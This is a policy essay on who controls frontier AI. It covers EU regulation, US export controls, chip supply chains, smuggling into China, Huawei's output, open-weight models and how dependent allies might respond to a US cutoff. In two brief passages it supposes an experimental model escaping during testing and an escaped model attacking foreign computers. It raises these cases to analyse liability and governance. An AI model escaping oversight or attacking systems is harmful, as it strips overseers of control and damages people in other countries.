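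The Commission's power is limited to the EU market, however. It could order Anthropic to stop offering a model to the hospital in Munich, but it could not stop the company from training the model in Indiana or selling it in Ohio. The act also largely does not cover models that a lab uses only internally, so its duties would be hard to apply to an experimental model that escaped during testing. Withdrawing a model also hurts European customers as well as the lab. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU without being ordered to, citing regulatory uncertainty.

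The US government opposes such rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital laws he considered discriminatory. Europe buys most of its AI chips from American designers, so the Commission has to consider that a large fine on an American lab could cost Europe more than it brings in. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted "real AI sovereignty" built on American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

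On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary agreement. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which host the leading labs, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the five American labs. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors under the White House Accord six weeks earlier, which suggests that auditing was not their main objection.

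### Does the host owe other countries a say?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Only the host country can act quickly on frontier models.
2. The risks and benefits of those models fall on people everywhere.
3. People whom a decision exposes to serious harm are owed a say in it.

The claim about speed is mostly true of stopping a model. The June letter took effect worldwide, whereas the European Commission could have removed Anthropic's models only from Europe. The claim is less true of seeing or directing a model, since Washington depended on companies for both. China also has labs that are only months behind, so the argument applies to Beijing as well.

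The claim about worldwide effects is the easiest to defend. The labs' discoveries about encryption affect anyone who sends a confidential message, and foreign hospitals use the same models as American hospitals. Foreigners also had no part in the June decision to cut them off from Fable 5.

The moral premise, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is harder to defend. Political philosophers call it the all-affected principle, and a common objection is that it would give too many people a say. American interest rates affect people everywhere, yet few think that Brazilians should vote on them. A narrower version rests on an old rule of international law that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State.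 In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. No court has applied the rule to an AI model, but an escaped model that attacked foreign computers would be a fairly similar case.

One reply, based on the national interest, is that American companies and investors paid for frontier AI and that the government's first duty is to its own citizens. Limits that other countries placed on American labs might also not bind Chinese ones, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". These are reasons not to give other countries a veto, but they make a weak case for refusing to warn an ally that a model has found a way into its hospitals' computers. A warning would require little of the United States and might protect Americans who depend on the same software.

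Another reply is that giving foreigners a say would weaken democracy. Americans can vote out a government that handles AI badly, and in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. An international body would not answer to voters, and some of its members would be dictatorships. But voters can hold officials responsible only for what they can see, so a secret framework for reviewing models weakens this reply. Publishing the framework would help both foreigners and Americans.

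The best practical objection is that consultation could take too long. If a model were helping attackers break into power stations, consulting 50 governments before restricting it would be reckless. The nuclear agreement avoids this delay by requiring prompt notice but not prior permission. The US government could likewise restrict a model at once, tell affected governments why, and hear their objections before making the restriction permanent.

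Some people worry less about foreigners' rights than about any one government controlling frontier AI. A president who could decide which models exist and who may use them could turn them against domestic opponents as well as other countries. On this view, a lab's freedom to refuse the Pentagon is a useful check, and so is a European regulator's power to demand documents that the US government wants to keep secret. A world authority with the president's powers over AI would pose the same danger. Spreading frontier AI development among more countries would reduce the danger, but might also leave more labs racing one another with weaker safeguards. Courts, published rules and a duty to notify other governments would restrain the US government without adding more competing labs, though a government determined to abuse its power could ignore a duty to notify more easily than it could ignore a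 court.

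## Where does American control run out?

Courts and voters can restrain how Washington uses its power over AI companies. Washington also has less control over things that American law reaches poorly or not at all, such as a factory in Taiwan or a file on a computer in Munich. American companies design the best AI chips, but they depend on three other countries to make them.

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies and packages them with the memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company. Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind.

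### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

TSMC is hard to replace because much of its advantage comes from experience. Competitors can buy the same machines but have struggled to get as many working chips from each wafer of silicon. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but they may still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use them.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four companies needed only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers and could get more by outbidding phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging. Taiwan's exports of AI-related equipment to the United States rose nearly sevenfold between early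 2022 and spring 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*.

Washington has leverage in return, because TSMC relies on American customers, design software and machines, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. That leverage is enough to keep TSMC from knowingly supplying Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, but it can't protect TSMC's factories from a blockade or an earthquake.

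ASML's best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light. The company and its suppliers took decades to develop them, and nobody else sells such a machine. Some of the key parts come from California, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting sales of the machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. American influence has done less to stop sales of the older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict both sales and servicing, but it would work much better with the cooperation of allies whose companies would lose sales.

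HBM is hard to make because it consists of stacked memory dies, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. It has been the tightest part of the supply chain since 2025. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The Korean companies in turn depend on American buyers, and their factories in China need American permission to import some tools. Still, Washington can stop SK Hynix from selling to China far more easily than it can make the company produce more.

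### Who would lose more from a chip shock?

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The model traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it can count chips inside other products, such as the controller in a washing machine. It simulates both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains. Models of this type usually assume that industries keep using the same mix of inputs, so they describe the first months of a crisis better than years of adjustment.

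The 2.7 ratio compares whole economies, and frontier AI may well be an exception. American labs get almost all their new chips through Taiwan, whereas Huawei now has most of its chips made in China. Chip makers added about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If Taiwan's factories had stopped that January, the labs would have had to share little more than the other 7 million. Existing data centers would have kept running, but the growth in computing power that keeps American labs ahead would have nearly stopped.

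The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* suggests that Washington use this dependence to make a business case for stability, including to Beijing. Epoch AI's ratio supports that case because it implies that a war would damage the Chinese economy more. The ratio would be less reassuring if Chinese leaders cared more about stopping American AI than about their own losses.

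### China's chokepoint

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. These metals go into the strong magnets in disk drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. The ores exist in many countries, but refining them causes pollution and earns little profit, and new plants take years to build.

China has already used its position in rare earths as leverage. It tightened its export controls on them in October 2025, the same month that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States had the upper hand in an escalating trade war. The outcome looks more like a draw than American dominance, since both governments gave ground in November. Washington suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms,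 and Beijing suspended its newest controls.

The United States could also come to depend on China for foundational semiconductors, the simpler chips found in most electronics. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese factories are expanding so fast in these chips that they could drive competitors out of business. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes American strategy for concentrating on advanced chips and models, which makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides China's strength in raw materials and components.

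### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

American export rules also fail to keep some of the chips they cover out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of the compute inside China and roughly what xAI had at the time.

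Indictments and press investigations describe cases of chips going missing outside China that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China.

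The researchers therefore reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling is detected. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. The median result was about 530,000.

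The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, who advertise fairly openly. If 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 169,000 chips for 2024. Adding chips that bypass the dealers brings the median estimate to about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years.

The two results are close, but both rest on guesses about activity that people try to hide. Other estimates offer limited confirmation because ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 built on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI took part of its method from the same study.

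Newer smuggling cases include charges against industry insiders. The Justice Department has charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors announced indictments of nine people that month, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The prosecutions don't show whether total smuggling has fallen since 2025, because an increase in cases could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

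### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

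Memory limits Huawei most. Only about 240,000 of its chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 will use slower memory. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, including about 7 million that Samsung shipped that month. The stockpile has reduced the effect of the controls for almost two years, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

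If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers provided, it would reach only about 11 percent. These forecasts could be too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But the Council calculated that 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power, so Huawei could make more chips than forecast and remain far behind.

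Other Chinese companies also make AI processors. One broker estimates that Huawei supplied about a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, and another estimates that all Chinese makers together supplied 40 percent. If both are roughly right, doubling Huawei's output gives a crude national total, which would still be under 8 percent of Nvidia's output.

Peak speed probably overstates these chips' real performance, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In a sign of progress, however, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

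Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about as much as the largest had in August 2024. The estimate is based on satellite images, which show when cooling fans start turning, and on the chips Huawei was likely to have. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, almost twice as much as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025, but China can probably supply the extra electricity more easily than it can supply better chips.

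American control after 2030 may depend on lithography. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, told ChinaTalk that China could approach or match American chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing immersion machines at the present rate. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the center projects that stopping tool exports now could leave China making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The center favors a ban, and its projection depends on how soon China learns to build these machines itself, which is very hard to know.

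### Models that nobody can recall

The June shutdown of Fable 5 could not be repeated with an open-weight model, because downloaded copies can run without a connection to the developer. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can delete those copies, nor can the developer, and withdrawing the license has little effect on users nobody can identify.

The US government could still forbid American cloud companies to offer Chinese models, and policymakers have discussed restrictions on them, according to Singh. A hospital in Munich that ran such a model on its own machines would not be affected, but it would need suitable chips. Storing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes at least four of Nvidia's B300s, and running it takes additional memory. Chip controls therefore still limit how many people can use an open-weight model, and how heavily. The hospital would also depend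 on a Chinese lab continuing to publish new models, because its copy would not improve on its own.

If Chinese models keep trailing American ones by the current average of about six and a half months, one as capable as Fable 5 would appear in late December 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Elon Musk predicted one for early 2027 and that Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". The lag varies between skills, but if the average holds and the Chinese lab publishes its model's weights, restricting an American model would keep its abilities from foreigners for only about half a year.

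### What OpenRouter can and cannot measure

Chinese open-weight models account for 61 percent of the tokens processed by the top models on OpenRouter. Because this share is measured in tokens, a programming tool that rereads a million tokens of code counts as much as 2,000 letters of 500 tokens each. Developers tend to give such bulky work to cheap models, many of which are Chinese. The figure also excludes less popular models, direct purchases from the labs, and use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps.

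These features probably make Chinese models look more popular than they are. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because OpenRouter's data leaves out models that people run on their own machines, which is possible only with open weights. If the marketplace handled 5 percent of the world's AI use, its 61 percent would be about 3 percent of the total, and the Chinese share of the other 95 percent would still be unknown. The figure does show that many developers who can choose freely are willing to use a Chinese model.

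ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has each month (about 380 million), according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But governments' choices may be a better guide to lasting influence than consumer numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and one from the city of Rio de Janeiro both build on Alibaba's Qwen, and Washington can't revoke the copies of Qwen they started from.

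### Did the chip controls work?

Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale. They argue that three years of restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper, more independent industry, and that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It expected Chinese models to catch up on benchmarks but argued that America's far larger stock of chips would matter more, because compute determines both how well a country can train AI and how widely it can use it.

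Chinese executives' statements support the view that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said the company will train its models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more vulnerable because they have no other business to fund them through a long delay.

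| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models trail by about 6.5 months | The controls have not kept Chinese labs from following closely | How close they would be with free access to chips |
| Huawei makes under 4 percent of Nvidia's compute | Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia at scale | How much of the shortfall the controls caused |
| Chinese makers' share of the home market, 40 percent in 2025, could near 90 percent in 2028 | Chinese buyers are turning to domestic chips | Whether they get enough computing power from them |
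| Tencent and Alibaba report shortages | A lack of compute is affecting real plans | How much Beijing's own policies contribute |

Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington allows and which is better than anything Huawei sells. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore its own choice, made to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Spending also explains part of the gap in computing power. Heffernan cites projections that the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while four large Chinese companies would spend $102 billion. That is a ratio of 7.5 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 in computing power. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted, so spending isn't a fully separate cause.

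The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that denying chips to China made it stronger, because China still had so much access to them. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign machines provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Distillation also let Chinese labs learn from American models. China had made chip independence a national goal years before the controls began in 2022. The controls probably sped up that effort, since Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. But they could have helped Huawei and still left Chinese labs with much less compute than they would otherwise have had.

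Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many headlines about Chinese progress mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. One example is the forecast that Chinese makers will supply 90 percent of their home market. They could reach that share while the market is still severely short of computing power.

The November 2026 limits on rented compute will be a better test, but not a quick one, because the largest Chinese companies are believed to hold big stockpiles of Nvidia chips. If Chinese labs are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, with much less access to American hardware, the case for the controls will look considerably weaker. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because American labs are also cracking down on distillation and either measure could have caused it.

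## What can countries that depend on American AI do?

China has responded to American controls by building its own chips and models at great expense. American allies had little reason to do the same while they could buy whatever American companies sold. That changed in 2026, when the best models became so good at hacking that the US government began to decide which foreigners could use them.

### From waiting list to shutdown

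Germany and several other European countries asked for Claude Mythos as soon as Anthropic announced it in April. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it (IBTimes UK, *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*). In early June Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later the Commerce Department's letter cut them all off (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington refused (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

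The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France a few days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier challenged critics to "find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

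Washington had lifted the controls by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7, but the allies were still frustrated. Politico reported that President Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because his government decides which allies get the models most useful for cyber defense. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Allies had an obvious reason to want it to defend their own networks, but the subject was barely on the official agenda. According to Cybersecitalia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026), a White House official said the administration was still working with allies on collective security.

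Later that summer the British government ordered an urgent estimate of how much losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI would damage the country. Officials expected to finish the estimate, which would cover the economy and cybersecurity, within weeks, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. A government source thought that even a few weeks without a new model would hurt. That seems slightly overstated, because a London bank that kept its existing models could work as before. A year-long ban would be much worse, since the bank's rivals in New York would have better models.

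Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging, because Anthropic could not shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans too. But if labs start checking their customers' nationality, Washington could cut off one country with little effect on Americans.

Britain also has less access to new American models than it once did. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, used to test American models before release, but the US government has asked labs to withhold new ones from it, according to IPPR's *Locked in*. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026) writes in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that officials suspect the institute's access now depends on the US government as well as the labs.

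Many Europeans saw the June shutdown as proof of an American "kill switch", a power to disable other countries' technology at will. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided but was not a deliberate move against Europe. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, thinks officials never seriously considered the effect on allies. This is only partly reassuring, because the threat of retaliation, which may deter a deliberate cutoff, can't deter officials who aren't thinking about other countries.

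A dependent country may want protection from American demands for data, cutoffs, and pressure to change its own policies in return for access. The Trump administration has already linked access to American AI to unrelated trade demands, according to Lawfare.

| Option | Data demands | Cutoffs | Policy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build frontier models at home | Strong protection if no American company runs them | Strong for existing models, weak for new chips | Moderate protection |
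| Become hard to replace | No protection | Some, if the cutoff is deliberate | Some protection |
| Concentrate on using American models | No protection | Exposure grows with use | Exposure grows with use |
| Run open-weight models locally | Strong protection | Strong for installed copies, weak for new chips | Moderate, with some exposure to China |
| Obtain American assurances | Depends on the terms | Some, mainly through notice and delay | Some protection |

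### Building frontier models at home

Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, argued in Le Monde that Europe should build its own frontier models. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarizes his argument that nobody owned the protocols of the internet, so European companies could build on them without permission, whereas a closed AI model has an owner who decides what applications built on it can do. The owner can also raise the price, retire a version or cut off access. If Europe leaves the frontier to others, Mensch expects it to get only "second tier export versions". Mistral would profit from the policy he recommends, but the June shutdown supports his point that an owner can cut off access.

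The EU estimates that sovereign AI would cost up to €18 billion. Research commissioned by the trade body CCIA Europe put the cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe has an interest in a high figure because most of its members are American companies that could lose European customers, while the EU has an interest in a low one because it is promoting the policy. Neither sum would keep a lab at the frontier. The higher estimate works out to €11.5 billion a year, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

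*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that a serious attempt would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. ("Middle powers" here means countries with substantial resources but no frontier labs to match the American and Chinese ones.) The estimate looks realistic, since Anthropic's existing commitments alone come to nearly as much by the end of 2030.

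In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) names the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be less reliable members because they need American security guarantees. Washington could try to split the group by offering one member data centers and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, researchers and infrastructure at the start, in a way they can't easily reverse.

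Governments would have to borrow heavily for a project with no clear business case, and Leicht doubts that they will. Even a successful lab would still need American-designed chips. Washington couldn't switch off the lab's existing models, but it could refuse licenses for the chips needed to train new ones.

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a cheaper approach, in which middle powers pool research on other approaches to AI, including robotics, in the hope of a breakthrough that lowers the cost of competing. Leicht objects that such research could produce results only after far more advanced American systems are already in use.

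Britain has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which would cover about six days of Anthropic's recent compute spending. In October the government's science advisers suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. The advisers also want Britain to keep its access to the best foreign models. A modest public model might keep a benefits office working during a cutoff from American models, though it couldn't replace Mythos in cyber defense.

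### Becoming hard to replace

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht favors an alliance based on "mutual technological leverage", in which allies supply things that American AI can't do without in exchange for close involvement in it. The Netherlands already has such an asset in ASML's lithography machines. Countries without one could look for whatever will stay scarce when AI is plentiful, such as factories and the knowledge of how to run them.

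Winter-Levy and co-authors reach a similar conclusion by comparing futures that differ in how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have both the motive and the means to ration access, and a country with a chokepoint of its own will be much better off than one without. If cheap models are nearly as good, access to the frontier matters less. They find that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every case, and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers most.

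In a later essay, Leicht extends the strategy to manufacturing. American labs would supply models, European manufacturers would supply data and expertise, and governments would encourage joint ventures between them. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily exploit the partnership. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) that this plan would make Europe depend on American companies in its factories, as it already does for cloud computing.

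Caffarra's *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) makes the economic argument most clearly. The partner with more bargaining power takes most of the profit, and bargaining power depends on how well each side could manage without the other. A factory that has built its operations around one lab's model and cloud cannot quickly switch to another. The model may also have processed the factory's trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. A long-term contract would offer little protection because nobody can foresee everything it needs to cover. Caffarra points out that app stores needed apps, but this gave app developers little power over Apple and Google.

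This objection is much stronger for factories than for lithography. ASML can sell a machine without teaching the buyer how to build one, whereas a German toolmaker that shares its production data may give away part of what made it valuable. The toolmaker could reduce the risk by keeping its data in its own systems and regularly testing a second model, but this would cost money and lose some benefits of close integration.

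Even ASML gives the Netherlands only limited leverage. The country lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. It could threaten to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers, but if it did so, ASML would lose sales and might lose the parts it buys from California. Leicht concedes in *The Moonshot* that economic incentives may not restrain an administration that acts quickly and for domestic reasons.

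IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* finds that Britain's strengths in chip design and AI applications give it little bargaining power. The think tank wants Britain to negotiate access jointly with other middle powers.

### What Pax Silica commits its signers to

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. Signers of its declaration agree to cooperate on everything from critical minerals and energy to chips and AI models, to look for joint investments, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duties, so it doesn't oblige the United States to sell anyone a chip or keep a model available.

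The EU joined in late June, while Washington was still restricting Fable 5. France had objected until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. He mainly wanted a guarantee of access to American chips and models. He returned without one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*.

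Both sides therefore kept most of their freedom to act. This benefits the United States more, because it can interrupt a service that Europeans use every day, while Europe's main leverage is over equipment that takes months to deliver.

### Using American models instead of building rivals

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is far cheaper than building a frontier model. A hospital that uses Claude well can save doctors' time without the country having to train its own model, and the country can spend the savings on training staff and improving its electricity grid.

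Mensch calls this reasoning a fundamental error because the owner of the model can change the terms later. The two positions can be combined, however. For example, Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 that is meant to help German manufacturers use AI while relying less on American computing providers, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026). The data center still uses Nvidia chips.

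The European Commission has also pursued both aims. In June it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services into four levels of independence from foreign control and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. A month later it was seeking more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Regnier added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

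In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) objects that the proposed act deals mainly with who owns a service, although a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and models. Chavez used to head public policy at Google Cloud, which would lose business under the act, but the objection is sound for cutoffs, because a European-owned service could still lose access to that technology. European ownership protects better against American demands for data, since an American warrant can't easily reach a European company with no American business.

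The more a country uses American AI without a backup, the more a cutoff would disrupt. In The National, Naomi Haefner, a professor of AI and innovation, suggests that businesses ask how much of their work would stop if an AI supplier vanished tomorrow. Airbus is moving its most critical applications to a French cloud provider but keeping less sensitive work on American platforms. A second American supplier would help if one lab failed or raised its prices, but not if the US government restricted both.

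Governments could make switching easier through their own purchases. IPPR recommends writing the right to change suppliers into public contracts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others open public procurement to one another's companies on binding terms, which would give those companies steady revenue and practical experience. Taxpayers might have to accept higher prices or weaker products while the alternatives improve.

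### Depending on Chinese models

Open-weight models offer the quickest protection from a cutoff, because nobody outside the Munich hospital could switch off a copy running on its own machines. Patient data would also stay in the building, so there would be no American provider to serve with a warrant for it.

Many of the best such models are Chinese, and Reiners worries that Europeans will find them irresistible just as Europe has begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology more seriously. Running a model offline prevents the developer from reading users' requests, but it doesn't remove what the developer trained into the model. Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the official line on them. This could matter in a school, but it hardly matters in a letter about a knee operation. Hidden flaws in the code a model writes would be harder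 to detect, so a hospital should test that code before using it.

A dependent country can retrain an open-weight model to correct some of these problems, but it would still rely on others for better models, and Lawfare notes that American and Chinese labs may stop releasing them. Mistral publishes open-weight models too, and considers its latest the best open-weight model from outside China. Governments might get more for their money by maintaining such a model than by trying to match the most advanced ones, particularly if several countries shared the cost. The hospital could then keep working through a cutoff without relying on Beijing or Washington for updates.

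### Could Washington make a credible promise?

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, urges the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its AI. Reiners argues that shutting down services is a poor way to coerce allies because it hurts America's most profitable companies, and the US government has better tools. If so, the government would give up little by promising not to cut off access to apply political pressure. The "trusted partner" scheme would be weaker than a guarantee because, CEPA warns, the government could remove a country from the list at will.

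Chavez thinks no government would promise never to use these powers, and proposes rules for using them against allies that meet agreed security standards:

- a cutoff would need a specific reason, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users or stealing model weights;
- the partner would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem;
- officials would have to name the law they were using, so that a cutoff couldn't pass for a company's own decision;
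- a restriction on a dangerous model would have to be as narrow as possible;
- AI systems essential to services such as health care would keep running.

Chavez wants American prosecutors in criminal investigations to request data directly from a foreign hospital or government body rather than from its provider. Secret intelligence collection needs other limits, because notifying the organization would defeat its purpose.

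These rules would have required a narrower order in June, or at least an explanation of why a narrower one wouldn't work. But they also allow faster action in a real emergency, and officials believed they faced one. The promise would therefore be much stronger if a court or a joint panel could review the judgment that an emergency exists within days.

A president can cancel an executive promise at any time, while the export and sanctions laws stay in force. Chavez calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint" and wants Congress to put the limits into law. Until then, a public promise could still have some value. American officials have called their assurance of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", and although it isn't a law, breaking it would give every other buyer a reason to distrust similar assurances.

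Satellite navigation offers a better precedent. The United States used to make the civilian GPS signal less accurate on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. In a comparable arrangement for AI, labs might place an encrypted copy of a model in an allied country, which could unlock it if the service stopped. Labs would have good reason to resist, because every extra copy is another target for thieves. The risk may be acceptable for a model that is no longer at the frontier.

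### What using leverage costs Washington

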